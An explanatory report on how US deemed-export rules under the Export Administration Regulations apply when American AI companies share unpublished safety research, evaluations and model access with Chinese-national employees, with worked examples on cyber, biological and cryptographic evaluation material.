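# US deemed-export rules and unpublished AI safety research shared with Chinese nationals at American AI companies

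## What a deemed export is, and whom it affects at AI companies

A deemed export is a disclosure of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. US law treats it as an export to that person's country, even if nothing crosses a border. For example, a Chinese citizen on a work visa might join the safety team at an American AI company. At the San Francisco office, a colleague shares an unpublished evaluation report describing how well the company's next model can break into computer networks, which tests the team ran, and what code they used to run them. If the report contains technology that needs a licence for China, and no exemption applies, the company has made an unlicensed export to China.

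The Deemed Export Advisory Committee, a panel of industry, university and former government figures that advised the Secretary of Commerce, explained the reason for the rule in *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007): a person who receives knowledge in the United States can readily take it abroad. Without such a rule, a company that needed a licence to email a design to Shanghai could avoid the requirement by explaining the design to a visitor from Shanghai.

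### The law and its vocabulary

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave the President authority over these exports. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, the President is to use it primarily through the Department of Commerce. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian items and "dual-use" items, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. Purely military items come under separate State Department rules. An "item" can be a physical good, software or technology. "Technology" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. Congress defined it in the U.S. Code to include information "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item", written or not.

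The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, makes everything in the United States "subject to the EAR" unless an exclusion applies. An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. Whether it needs one depends first on the Commerce Control List, the BIS catalogue of sensitive items. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), such as 4E001, where 4 stands for computers and E for technology. The entry also lists the reasons for control, such as national security, which exporters use to work out which countries they need a licence to export to. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list is EAR99. An EAR99 item seldom needs a licence, but it can if the government restricts the recipient or the intended use.

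A licence is permission from BIS for a particular export. China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong, belongs to Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. BIS often uses this group to define the scope of its strictest rules. For example, a rule of 19 November 2026 restricts data centres outside these countries from providing significant amounts of advanced computing to companies headquartered in them, as the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

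The Deemed Export Advisory Committee traced the deemed-export rule to the Export Administration Act of 1979. The Bureau of Export Administration, which later became BIS, wrote the rule explicitly into the regulations on 22 March 1994 in a short amendment, *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1994). The agency said the amendment codified a "long standing interpretation" that releasing technical data or source code to a foreign national amounts to an export to that person's home country. It invited no comment beforehand, partly because, it said, the amendment imposed no new control. The 1979 Act lapsed in 2001, and successive presidents kept the regulations in force under emergency powers until Congress passed the 2018 Act. Congress then put the rule into statute, and the U.S. Code's definition of "export" now includes the release of technology or source code to a foreign person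 in the United States.

In 2007 the Deemed Export Advisory Committee found that the United States was the only member of the multilateral export-control groups to license deemed exports. The other members relied largely on visa screening, intelligence and commercial intellectual-property law.

### Four questions that decide a case

A company that wants to know whether it may show the evaluation report to its new researcher has to work through four questions:

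1. Is the recipient a foreign person?
2. Would the company be releasing technology or source code to that person?
3. Do the EAR require a licence to export that material to China?
4. Does an exclusion or a licence exception apply?

The company needs a licence only if the answers run yes, yes, yes and no.

Whether the rule covers a recipient depends as much on immigration status as on nationality. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance page *Deemed exports*, the rule does not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents. Refugees and people with asylum are also exempt, but a work visa does not exempt its holder. The researcher in the example is therefore a foreign person, while a colleague who also holds a Chinese passport but has a green card is not. If a person has ties to more than one foreign country, their most recent citizenship or permanent residency normally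 determines which country the export goes to.

Under Part 734, a release happens when a foreign person inspects something in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone passes either of them on in speech or writing. *Key Definitions*, Boston College's export-control guidance, lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as typical occasions. At an AI company, the equivalents would be a talk at a team meeting, a code review, or a visitor reading a screen. The foreign person doesn't have to be an employee, so a release to a seminar guest counts as much as one to a new hire. The deemed-export rule covers source code, the text that programmers write, but not object code, the machine-readable version that a computer runs.

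The hardest of these questions for safety research is whether the material needs a licence for China. The company must first decide whether the report contains technology as the law defines it, since BIS does not regulate information outside that definition. It must then find the ECCN, if there is one, and check whether the reasons for control apply to China. The government can also impose a licence requirement by direct order. It did so in June 2026, and for a time every foreign employee of Anthropic needed a licence to use two of the company's models.

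A company may be able to share material without a licence under either an exclusion or a licence exception. An exclusion takes material outside the EAR entirely, so they cannot require a licence for it. Published work is excluded, as are the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish and are free to publish. Once a company decides to keep research results proprietary, however, any technology or software in them becomes subject to the EAR, even if the same results would have been free of control in a conference paper. Under a licence exception, the item stays controlled, but the exporter may release it without applying for a licence if it meets the stated conditions.

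### What unpublished safety work consists of

"AI safety research" is not a legal category. An AI company uses the term for work that varies considerably in what a reader could learn from it.

Some unpublished safety research consists of methods. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is computing from the numerical activity inside it. They produce tools (code that records the activity and picks out patterns in it) and findings, for example that a certain pattern tends to appear when the model is about to give an answer that conflicts with information available to it. Alignment training aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, and the unpublished part consists of training data, scoring rules, code, and notes on which training methods failed. This work is hard to separate from ordinary model development, because a technique that teaches a model to follow instructions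 faithfully also makes the model more useful, so a competitor would want it.

Other safety work consists of test results. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities measure whether a model could help someone do things like attack a computer network or make a pathogen. A report on these evaluations may contain only scores, which reveal little about how the developer built the model. It may also include full transcripts in which the model writes working attack code or explains a laboratory procedure. The sensitive information in those transcripts is about hacking or biology, not AI. Safeguard tests record attempts to get past a model's refusals and filters, including the prompts that succeeded. Incident reports describe what happened when a model misbehaved in training or in use, and often include logs that can reveal a good deal about the company's internal systems.

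Safety staff also work with the models themselves, often testing them months before the public sees them. Some need only a chat window or a programming interface to send questions and read answers. Interpretability researchers usually need more access because they study the inside of the model, which can mean working directly with its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Unlike a chat transcript, a copy of the weights gives someone who knows the model's architecture a working model. In January 2025, BIS added an entry to the Commerce Control List, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of certain closed models. It stopped enforcing the entry that May and removed it in November 2026.

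One new employee may come across all of these within a month. The company therefore has to ask the four questions about each document, repository and model separately, rather than once for the whole safety team.

### How many researchers the rule could reach

The relevant number is how many researchers at American AI companies are Chinese citizens without a green card or protected status. The published figures measure other things, mainly where researchers earned their undergraduate degrees.

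The largest recent count is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026. They followed more than 10,000 authors of papers at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and classed anyone with an undergraduate degree from China as Chinese in origin. They found that 57% of the authors were Chinese in origin and that 34% of all the authors worked in the United States. The NeurIPS authors entered their own career histories on the conference's submission platform, as Stan (2026) reported in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*.

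Among researchers working in the United States, the share with a Chinese first degree rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* gives the 2022 share as 38%, from an earlier edition of the same study, so the 2025 share should be about 42%. This figure is approximate because the two editions differ slightly on 2022. In the earlier edition, 42% of that year's researchers worked in the United States, compared with 46% in the new one. The upward trend is still clear enough, since the share was 27% in 2019, according to *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025).

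These percentages cover universities as well as companies. A follow-up by Sheehan and Zhuang gives some idea of the split. Of 100 researchers with Chinese first degrees who were at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still in the United States in 2025. Forty-one of them worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts.

Figures for individual companies are scarcer and reach the public second-hand. An article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), relays an analysis by *The Economist* in which 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 held at least one degree from a Chinese university. It also cites a leaked list on which half of the first staff of Meta's superintelligence lab came from China. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reports that seven of the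 11 researchers Meta named when it announced the lab were born in China. The GPT-5 figure is a better guide to a whole company because it covers everyone credited on a major model rather than 11 prominent hires.

None of these measures tracks citizenship, and they can classify the same person differently. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who grew up in Sichuan and studied at Princeton, is Chinese by birthplace and American by first degree. Neither fact matters under the export rule. A Tsinghua graduate who has since become a permanent resident counts as Chinese in the Carnegie data but is not a foreign person under the EAR. A Chinese citizen who went to college in Michigan and now works on a visa is a foreign person, but is not counted as Chinese in that data. Sheehan and Zhuang call the first degree only a "rough proxy" for country of origin.

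Some figures come closer to measuring legal status, but they cover other groups of people. Non-citizens earn nearly half of AI-relevant doctorates in the United States, according to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025). That figure includes non-citizens of every nationality, some of whom may hold green cards. He and Eckhardt of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, estimate that 4.3% of the American AI workforce holds an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. Their estimate does not distinguish between nationalities, omits people on other visas, and covers a far larger population than the research staff of a few leading companies.

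The rule probably covers a smaller share of research staff as Chinese nationals than the figures on first degrees from China suggest. Many of the people counted in those figures have been in the US for years, long enough for some to have become permanent residents, whom the rule doesn't cover. Those permanent residents likely outnumber the Chinese citizens whom the figures miss because they took their first degrees elsewhere. That would put the share at OpenAI under 15%. None of the figures separates safety teams from other researchers.

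## Who counts as a Chinese national, and what counts as a release

The EAR have no category called "Chinese national". A company first decides whether the recipient is a foreign person, and then which country the disclosure is treated as an export to. Holding a Chinese passport is not enough by itself to decide either question.

### Foreign persons and their countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's definition of a foreign person, in section 772.1 of the EAR, excludes US citizens, green-card holders and "protected individuals" such as refugees. Under the bureau's *Deemed Export FAQs*, which predate 2013, the deemed-export rule covers everyone else in the country, including tourists, diplomats and airline crew.

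The exemptions start when the government grants the status. A researcher who has waited four years for a green card and someone whose asylum claim is pending are both still foreign persons. Once the green card is granted, disclosures to that researcher inside the United States are no longer exports, because section 734.18 excludes transfers between people in the country who are not foreign persons. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), the rule that gave most of these definitions their present form, that this holds whatever route a message takes between two such people.

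The deemed-export rules do not govern hiring. BIS tells employers they may hire a foreign national who has valid work papers, and need a licence only if they intend to release technology that requires one.

Under section 734.13, a release to a foreign person counts as an export to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, regardless of birthplace. BIS added this rule in 2016 to codify a policy it had long followed. Its FAQs give the example of an Indian citizen with permanent residency in the United Kingdom. For as long as that residency lasts, a release to that person counts as an export to the UK, even if it happens during a visit to Germany or the United States. The same is true if the person later becomes a British citizen and keeps the Indian passport.

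Permanent residency abroad can be hard to establish, since some countries have no equivalent of a green card. Commenters on the 2016 rule asked for criteria, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied that the problem was too complex to resolve there. Its 2016 question-and-answer guide lists some factors: whether the person may live in the country indefinitely, work for any employer, and come and go without a visa. If the answer is still unclear, a company can ask BIS, which looks at where the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties are stronger.

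### Four researchers

Suppose the safety team in the earlier example hires four people who all grew up as Chinese citizens.

The first researcher is a Chinese citizen who works on an H-1B visa and has never held citizenship or permanent residency in another country. This researcher is a foreign person, and any release to them is an export to China. Ten years in California on visas would not change that. If the researcher had become a permanent resident of Singapore before moving to the US and still held that status, the release would be an export to Singapore, their most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

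The second has a green card and still travels on a Chinese passport. The company can share the evaluation report in its San Francisco office without asking how sensitive the contents are.

The third emigrated to Canada, became a Canadian citizen and then came to the United States on a work visa. This researcher is a foreign person too, but sharing technology with them counts as an export to Canada, and some technology needs a licence for every country except Canada. The most recent status counts, so a Canadian who later acquired permanent residency in China would count as Chinese. Even after a change of citizenship, if a company learns that someone may be involved with a prohibited body or activity, such as a missile programme, BIS regards the person's status as uncertain and expects the company to ask about it. The country also doesn't matter when a licence is required for all foreigners,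 as it was for Anthropic's foreign employees in June 2026.

The fourth holds a Hong Kong passport. Until 2020 the EAR treated Hong Kong separately from the mainland. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *New China/Hong Kong Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2021), the regulations have generally treated it like any other Chinese city since 23 December 2020, with the same licence requirements. That guidance covers shipments and doesn't mention passports, but it seems safe to conclude that a release to a researcher whose most recent status is in Hong Kong is an export to China. The Hong Kong government also issues its passport only to Chinese citizens. If a Hong Konger has since gained permanent residency in the UK, a release to them is an export to the UK instead.

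The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items, would treat the Canadian differently. Boston College explains that a release under the ITAR is an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency, so the same conversation would be an export to both Canada and China. The exemptions match those in the EAR, since the ITAR definition in eCFR's *§ 120.63 Foreign person* also leaves out US permanent residents and protected individuals.

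Most safety researchers will never handle ITAR material, but a company that also tests models for a weapons programme might. It could not use one screening question for both regimes, because the EAR require only a person's latest citizenship or residency, while the ITAR require a full history of both.

A visitor's employer can matter as much as nationality. BIS keeps an Entity List of organisations that need a licence to receive specified items. One of its FAQs considers an Indian national on sabbatical from a listed organisation who wants to join an American company's training programme, where staff will discuss proprietary technology that needs no licence for India. BIS says the company must apply for a licence because the visitor still works for the listed organisation, so a transfer to the visitor is a transfer to the employer. Someone who has left such an organisation after three years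 is treated like any other Indian national. By the same reasoning, a company could need a licence to share material with a scholar on leave from a listed Chinese university, even if its own Chinese employees can read that material without one.

### What it takes to reveal technology

The second of the four questions is whether a release has happened. If a foreign person has inspected something, the answer depends on what "reveals" means in section 734.15 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations.

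Before 2016, the definition of a release referred to visual inspection of American equipment and facilities. BIS dropped that phrase because a person can look at equipment without learning any technology from it. In the preamble, which explains the new rule, BIS added that inspection can also be by ear or by touch, and that a brief look at an item is not necessarily enough. BIS also said that there is no release if a foreign person could open a file but has not done so, because nobody has revealed anything.

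Three commenters worried that the rule's wording did not make this plain, and said BIS should require inspection to "actually" or "substantively" reveal technology. BIS declined because it thought the intent was already clear. The points about brief looks and unused access therefore appear in the preamble and the guide, but not in the regulation. BIS disclaims any enforceable rights arising from its guides on the page that lists them, *Guidance & Frequently Asked Questions*. A company that relies on these points has the ordinary meaning of "reveals" and the agency's published reading on its side, but no formal safe harbour.

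It is less clear how much the viewer's expertise counts. The draft 2016 rule referred to information "gleaned" through visual inspection. One commenter objected that what people glean depends on their ability, which an exporter cannot measure, and BIS changed the word to "revealed". Yet in the same preamble, BIS explains its point about equipment by saying that a viewer may not be able to glean technology from it. A researcher from a rival laboratory may learn a great deal from a graph of a training run that would mean nothing to a caterer. When the audience is specialist, it is prudent to assume that whatever a specialist could read off the screen has been revealed.

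### Source code and object code

Section 734.13 excludes object code from the definition of a deemed export. Object code is mostly useful for running a program, while a programmer can read source code and learn how the program works.

The exclusion applies only inside the United States. A Chinese researcher in San Francisco can run a compiled program without a deemed export of that program, even if its source code needs a licence for China. Emailing the same compiled file to Shanghai is an actual export of software and may need a licence.

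The exclusion is of limited help to an AI company because researchers write much of their code in Python and usually share it as readable text. Someone who can run an internal evaluation tool can therefore often read its code too.

### A working week

Whether the material is controlled technology is a separate question that depends on its content. Here we assume that it is controlled, that it needs a licence for China, and that the new researcher is the H-1B holder described above.

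At a team meeting, both what people say and what they show can be a release. A researcher who is a Chinese national need not speak, because listening to an explanation counts as inspection. A colleague who says only that a new tool flags deceptive answers has probably released nothing, because BIS does not count information about an item's basic function or purpose as technology. A colleague who also explains how to build the tool may well have released technology. If the researcher misses the meeting and watches a recording later, the release happens when they watch it.

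A shared document is released when the researcher reads it, not when they get permission to open it. The rule is less clear when a copy reaches the researcher's laptop but stays unread. Section 734.13 covers "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology to a foreign person. One commenter found "otherwise transferring" confusing, but BIS kept the phrase, explaining that releases are a subset of transfers. One could therefore argue that delivering a readable copy is an export even if the recipient never looks at it. However, BIS says in its guide that when a company merely provides access, the question is whether a release has actually occurred. That guidance fits a link to a document on the company's server better than it fits an attachment.

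Code repositories raise the same difficulty. If the researcher has permission to open 300 repositories but has opened only four, there is no release from the other 296. But programmers usually download a complete copy of a repository, including files they never read, and for those files the company has to rely on the argument that an unread copy reveals nothing.

The rules on passwords make it risky to leave repositories open on the assumption that nobody will look. Under section 734.15(b), a person who uses a password to obtain technology causes the release. BIS notes that this person is liable if the release needed a licence, even if they did not know the material was controlled. BIS wrote the provision partly so that the victim of a hack would not be responsible for the hacker's export. Someone who only puts technology into a database generally does not cause a later release from it.

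An employer that issues a password is in a weaker legal position than the victim of a hack. Under section 734.19, anyone who hands over "access information", such as a password or decryption key, needs authorisation if they know this will result in an unlicensed release. BIS defines knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and allows it to be inferred from wilful avoidance of the facts. A company that gives a researcher credentials for a repository central to the researcher's job could hardly claim not to know that the researcher would open it.

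An engineer who pastes controlled source code into a chat channel makes a written disclosure to whoever reads it. The disclosure is treated as an export to each foreign reader's own country, so one message can be an export to Canada, India and China at once. Channel members have only potential access to the code until they read the message, even if it stays in the archive. BIS says in its guide that a release to foreign nationals inside a company's own network is still a deemed export.

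Whiteboards are the closest equivalent in an AI office to the factory tours in the BIS guide. A visitor who walks past a diagram has probably learned nothing that counts as a release. A release is much more likely if the visitor sits facing the diagram through an hour-long meeting or photographs it. Under the guide, technology seen on a tour counts as published, and so falls outside the EAR, if the tour is truly open to everyone, including competitors, and any fee is reasonably related to its cost. Few AI companies would offer a tour of their research floor on those terms.

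The last case is an internal model that the researcher uses through a chat window. The researcher sees the model's answers but not its weights, so the session does not release the weights under the ordinary meaning of "reveals". The answers can still contain technology. If the model can search company files and quotes a controlled design document, the researcher has read that part of the document, just as if a colleague had emailed it. A separate dispute over whether prompting a hosted model is itself a release bears on the June 2026 order.

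### Files and calls that cross the border

Section 734.13 also covers actual exports, which include sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner. This rule applies whatever the employee's immigration status. A US citizen who flies to Beijing with controlled files on a laptop has exported them to China, even if nobody else sees them. The laptop is also an item, and BIS notes that it may need its own authorisation.

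Discussing controlled technology on a call with a colleague in Shanghai sends that technology to China. If the colleague is a foreign person, the conversation is also a release. The definition of a release covers exchanges "in the United States or abroad", so explaining the same technology to them in person in Shanghai counts too, even if no file has left California.

If an American company sends controlled technology to its Toronto office, that is an export to Canada. If the Toronto office then shows it to an employee who is a Chinese citizen with no Canadian residency, that is normally a "deemed reexport" to China, the equivalent of a deemed export for releases outside the United States.

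The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts some of these releases under section 734.20. The office must itself be authorized to receive the technology and have procedures to prevent diversion, and the recipient must be a permanent and regular employee. The office can meet the remaining condition by having the employee sign a non-disclosure agreement, screening them for "substantive contacts" with Country Group D:5 countries such as China, and keeping records of the screening. Nationality alone does not bar access under this test, though such contacts create a presumption of risk.

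The exemption is for entities outside the United States, so headquarters cannot use it for its own staff. As a result, a Chinese national at a Canadian subsidiary may be able to see technology after screening, while a Chinese colleague in San Francisco needs a licence. If the deemed-export rule is meant to stop knowledge from reaching China, it is hard to see why the employee in San Francisco should face the stricter test.

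### The carve-out for encrypted data

Read literally, the definition of an actual export would catch a company whose cloud provider copies its files to a server in Ireland. Section 734.18 prevents this for encrypted data. Sending, taking or storing technology or software is not an export if it meets four conditions:

1. The material is unclassified.
2. End-to-end encryption protects it.
3. The encryption meets a US federal standard, FIPS 140-2 or its successors, or works at least as well.
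4. Nobody intentionally stores the data in a Country Group D:5 country.

"End-to-end" here means that the data stays encrypted from the sender to the intended recipient, and that no third party gets the means to decrypt it. A chat service whose operator holds the keys would not qualify. In the 2015 draft, BIS would have allowed only the recipient to decrypt the data. Companies objected that they routinely decrypt and re-encrypt traffic on their own systems, and the final rule lets them do so within a "security boundary", for example to scan for malware. The boundary cannot span more than one country, so a company with offices in San Francisco and London cannot treat both offices as one boundary and send unencrypted files between them.

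Commenters also pointed out that internet traffic may pause on a server in China without the sender's knowledge. In response, BIS limited the fourth condition to intentional storage and added a note that data in transit does not count as stored.

The carve-out covers moving encrypted data, but not a foreign person reading it. In its guide, BIS gives the example of an American company with two employees in the UK, one American and one British, who both open controlled technology on a US server over a properly encrypted connection. The American's access is not an export, but the British employee's access is a release and needs the same authorisation as an export to the UK.

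The carve-out does not cover files intentionally stored in a D:5 country, such as China. An American employee in Beijing who views a file on a US server through such a connection, and saves nothing, appears to stay within the carve-out. Saving a copy to a laptop there would fall outside it, however strong the encryption. A Chinese colleague on the same trip needs authorisation for China to open the file, even without saving it.

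Under section 734.18(c), the ability to access technology in properly encrypted form is not a release. A Chinese engineer working in the United States on a visa can therefore maintain the backup servers that hold the safety team's encrypted files, provided the engineer does not use the keys to read them.

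## Which unpublished safety work is controlled at all

An AI company's unpublished research is usually subject to the EAR, but the company normally needs a licence to show it to a Chinese national only if it matches an entry on the Commerce Control List that applies to China. Most safety research matches no entry. The research that does is mostly about hacking, pathogens or codebreaking, and it would need a licence even if it had nothing to do with AI.

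### What falls outside the EAR

Under section 734.7 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations, unclassified technology or software counts as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. A post on an open website is enough. Under the same section, a researcher may also send an unpublished manuscript, dataset or algorithm to co-authors, reviewers or conference organisers, provided the researcher intends it to become public if it is accepted. A safety researcher in San Francisco can therefore exchange drafts of such a paper with a co-author in Beijing.

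When the Bureau of Industry and Security revised this section in 2016, one commenter called internet posting a loophole. The bureau kept it anyway and confirmed that published technology is not subject to the EAR. As a result, a company may need a licence to show one employee a document that it could post online for everyone.

The fundamental research exclusion in section 734.8 applies to work in science, engineering or mathematics of a kind that people ordinarily publish and share widely, if the researchers have accepted no proprietary or national-security restrictions. Before 2016, the EAR had separate provisions for universities, federal agencies and businesses. BIS merged them, so company and university research now qualify on the same criteria, although BIS still presumes that university research is fundamental.

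For a company, the difficult condition is that researchers must be free to publish. They can still be free to publish if the company checks that a paper does not compromise patent rights, provided this causes only a temporary delay, or if a sponsor checks that it does not reveal proprietary information the sponsor supplied. But if a review board can also veto a paper because competitors would learn too much or because the findings look dangerous, it is hard to call the researchers free to publish. The company would then be safer treating their results as subject to the EAR until the board approves them.

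A result comes under the EAR only once the company decides to keep it private, so a Chinese colleague who read it while everyone still planned to publish it did not receive an export. After that decision, the company has to check the result against the control list before the next briefing. The result can leave the EAR if the company later lifts the restriction. A delay in publication does not necessarily mean that a paper is restricted. BIS removed draft wording about delay after a commenter pointed out that publication often slips for reasons unrelated to a paper's content.

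The exclusion covers the results of research but not controlled material that goes into it. If a company lends controlled hacking tools to a professor for a study the professor will publish, the tools remain subject to the EAR.

### "Technology" and "required"

The EAR's definition of technology covers information necessary for an item's development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing. BIS's *Part 772* defines "development" broadly, as related to every stage before serial production, including design research, design analysis and the testing of prototypes. Much of what an AI company does before it releases a model would fit that description. BIS also says that whether the holder would readily share information with competitors is a fairly reliable guide to whether that information is subject to the EAR.

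Many technology entries on the control list are narrower than this definition because they cover only technology "required" for a listed item, meaning the portion "peculiarly responsible" for the characteristics that put the item on the list. BIS gives the example of a company that makes a switch for civil aircraft and later modifies it for military aircraft. The know-how common to both switches keeps its civil classification, and only the additional know-how for the military version gets the stricter classification. In 2015 BIS proposed a separate definition of "peculiarly responsible", but dropped it after a dozen commenters complained that it was confusing and would greatly extend the controls.

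The list does not name AI models or ways of training them, so general machine-learning methods match no entry and there is no listed item they could be "required" for. The nearest candidate is ECCN 4E001, the main technology entry for computers, since companies train models on advanced computers that need a licence for China. The entry covers technology for the development, production or use of such computers. Designing or building a computer does not require a training method. BIS reads "use" as requiring operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing together, and a training method involves operation at most.

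General methods are therefore EAR99. That can change quickly, because BIS can use its temporary 0Y521 series to control an item while it decides on a permanent classification. A company that is unsure can ask BIS to classify an item, but it may not rely on the answer as a ruling that the item is subject to the EAR.

### Interpretability methods and alignment recipes

Suppose the safety team has an unpublished interpretability method, consisting of code and written findings. The company has decided to keep it private, so neither exclusion applies. Engineers would use the method to diagnose and improve models, so at least part of it is probably technology for developing software. But that software is an AI model, which is not on the list, so the method is EAR99. The company can explain it to its H-1B researcher without a licence, unless the government has restricted the recipient or imposed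 a special requirement.

An alignment training recipe is more clearly technology, because someone would need it to reproduce the model's behaviour. But neither that nor its value to a competitor puts it on the control list, so it is also EAR99. A company that wants to keep the recipe from a rival has to rely on trade-secret law, contracts and its own access controls.

A file's contents can change how it is classified. To train a model to refuse dangerous requests, a team might assemble a dataset of such requests, some with full and accurate answers. The training method would still be EAR99, but the company would have to classify the answers by their subject matter. The same applies to an interpretability report that reproduces hazardous text to show how a model represents it.

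### A cyber evaluation with working exploit code

The evaluation report from the opening example is harder to classify. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program. Many exploits meet the EAR's definition of "intrusion software", which covers software designed to evade a computer's monitoring tools or defeat its protections. To meet the definition, the software must also be designed either to take or alter data or to make a program carry out outside instructions.

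One might expect the exploit to be the most tightly controlled part of the report. In fact, according to BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022), intrusion software is itself EAR99. The controls apply to two things around it:

- ECCN 4D004 covers software specially designed or modified to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software.
- ECCN 4E001.c covers technology for the development of intrusion software.

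These entries require a licence for every destination except Canada, unless a licence exception applies, according to the law firm Akin Gump's guide, *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*. The wording appears stable, since *Classification Details*, an unofficial copy of the list from June 2026, gives the matching hardware entry, 4A005, in the same terms as the 2022 FAQs.

The company therefore has to classify each part of the report separately. The scores are not technology for developing anything. The finished exploit is EAR99. The transcript is the part most likely to need a licence, because it may contain the model's explanations of why a flaw is exploitable, how to get past a particular defence and why earlier attempts failed. 4E001.c covers these design details if they amount to technology for developing intrusion software. The definition of technology does not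 depend on the author, so details written by a model can qualify. According to an essay on the law site Just Security, frontier models can probably already generate information controlled under both the EAR and the arms rules.

There is some logic to controlling the explanation more strictly than the working attack. An exploit often stops working once the vendor fixes the flaw, but someone who has learned how to build one can build another.

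The status of exploit source code is less certain. One of the FAQs excludes "machine-executable" exploits from the control, while another says, without that qualification, that disclosing exploit code is not controlled. Under the second answer, plain source code is EAR99 too. Code with detailed comments on how its author found and defeated each protection also contains development know-how, and a cautious company would classify it under 4E001.c.

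A program the evaluation team built to let a model launch exploits and control the machines it has broken into could fall under 4D004. For a Chinese researcher in San Francisco, only the program's source code matters, because the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code. A general-purpose model that can write exploits is hard to describe as "specially designed" for generating them. The description would fit better if the company had fine-tuned a version for that purpose.

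#### The carve-out for fixing vulnerabilities

Akin Gump's *New Controls on Cybersecurity Items* (2022) shows that the technology controls in 4E001 do not cover "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Material exempted this way is likely to be EAR99. Vulnerability disclosure includes reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, and analysing it with them. The purpose must be to resolve the flaw. BIS's examples of such people include software developers, system administrators and security teams.

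Whether the carve-out covers the new researcher depends on the researcher's job. If the model found a real flaw in the company's own systems and the researcher is on the team repairing it, colleagues may share the full explanation. Staff who coordinate a repair with an outside vendor should qualify too. A researcher who only wants to study how the model reasoned about the attack would not qualify, because BIS says the carve-out does not apply to recipients with no responsibility for remediation. The carve-out should not apply if the evaluators planted the flaws in a test network, because there is nothing to repair.

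BIS treats training similarly. Exercises in which one team attacks and another defends can qualify if they aim to find and fix flaws, but teaching a foreign organisation to exploit a flaw in support of offensive operations cannot.

These limits are looser than those BIS first proposed. Its draft in the Federal Register (2015) counted proprietary research on vulnerabilities and their exploitation as technology for developing intrusion software. After objections, the United States negotiated narrower wording and the carve-out with the Wassenaar Arrangement, the multilateral group that had agreed the original controls. The resulting rule does not control general descriptions of attackers' tactics or information about the discovery of a vulnerability.

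### A biological-risk evaluation containing expert protocols

Some evaluations compare a model's answers with laboratory protocols written by specialists. BIS lists the pathogens and toxins it controls in Category 1 of the control list, mainly in ECCNs 1C351 and 1C354, while 1C353 covers certain genetic material and modified organisms. ECCN 1E001 covers technology required to develop or produce listed materials, and most of its pathogen controls require a licence for every country, including Canada. ECCN 1E351 covers technology for disposing of the listed materials.

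The company would first check which organism each protocol concerns. If the organism is not on the list, the protocol is normally EAR99, although separate rules forbid exports that the company knows will contribute to biological weapons. If the organism is listed, the company would then check how much of the protocol has been published. A step that appears in an open journal article is outside the EAR even if the evaluation report is secret, but an expert's unpublished notes on how to make that step work are subject to the EAR.

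The remaining information must also be "required" for developing or producing the listed organism. General instructions for sterile technique or routine cell culture would not meet that test, because laboratories use them for many harmless purposes. An unpublished solution to a problem specific to producing a listed pathogen probably would, and the company would then need a licence to show it to a Chinese national. Evaluators who use a harmless stand-in organism reduce the problem but don't eliminate it, because technology required for a listed item stays controlled even when it also works for an unlisted one.

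Most people on a safety team don't need the protocols in the report. The scores, the list of topics and a general account of where the model made mistakes seldom reveal how to produce anything. If the company keeps the protocols in a separate file, its Chinese researcher can read the rest without a licence.

### An unpublished attack on an encryption scheme

Suppose a model finds a way to recover secret keys from a widely used encryption scheme, and the company tells nobody outside. ECCN 5D002 covers software that performs "cryptanalytic functions", which BIS defines as functions designed to defeat cryptographic mechanisms to obtain sensitive data or confidential values, such as passwords and keys. A program that carries out the attack would therefore fall under 5D002. An explanation of how to write it would fall under ECCN 5E002, which covers the technology for developing, producing or using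 such software. Without a licence exception, the company would need a licence to release either the source code or the explanation to a Chinese national.

These entries can also apply to the cyber evaluation. BIS treats password cracking as a cryptanalytic function, so if the model cracked a password while breaking into the test network, the company might have to classify one part of the transcript under 5E002 and another under 4E001.

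A theoretical result is harder to classify. The model might prove that a scheme is weaker than cryptographers believed without producing an attack that anyone can run, perhaps because the attack would need a larger quantum computer than any that exists. One could argue that the proof is technology for developing cryptanalytic software, since "development" includes design research and any future tool would depend on the proof. But a proof that gives no method for recovering a key is not obviously necessary for developing anything. The better test is probably whether a specialist could use the result to design an attack. Anthropic and OpenAI said in December 2026 that they had restricted access to their unpublished cryptographic findings, which they could do without settling this question.

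Once published, a paper describing the attack would no longer be subject to the EAR, but the program might still be. Published software classified under 5D002 remains subject to the EAR unless it meets extra conditions. Encryption source code printed in a book is not subject to the EAR, but the same code in electronic form is.

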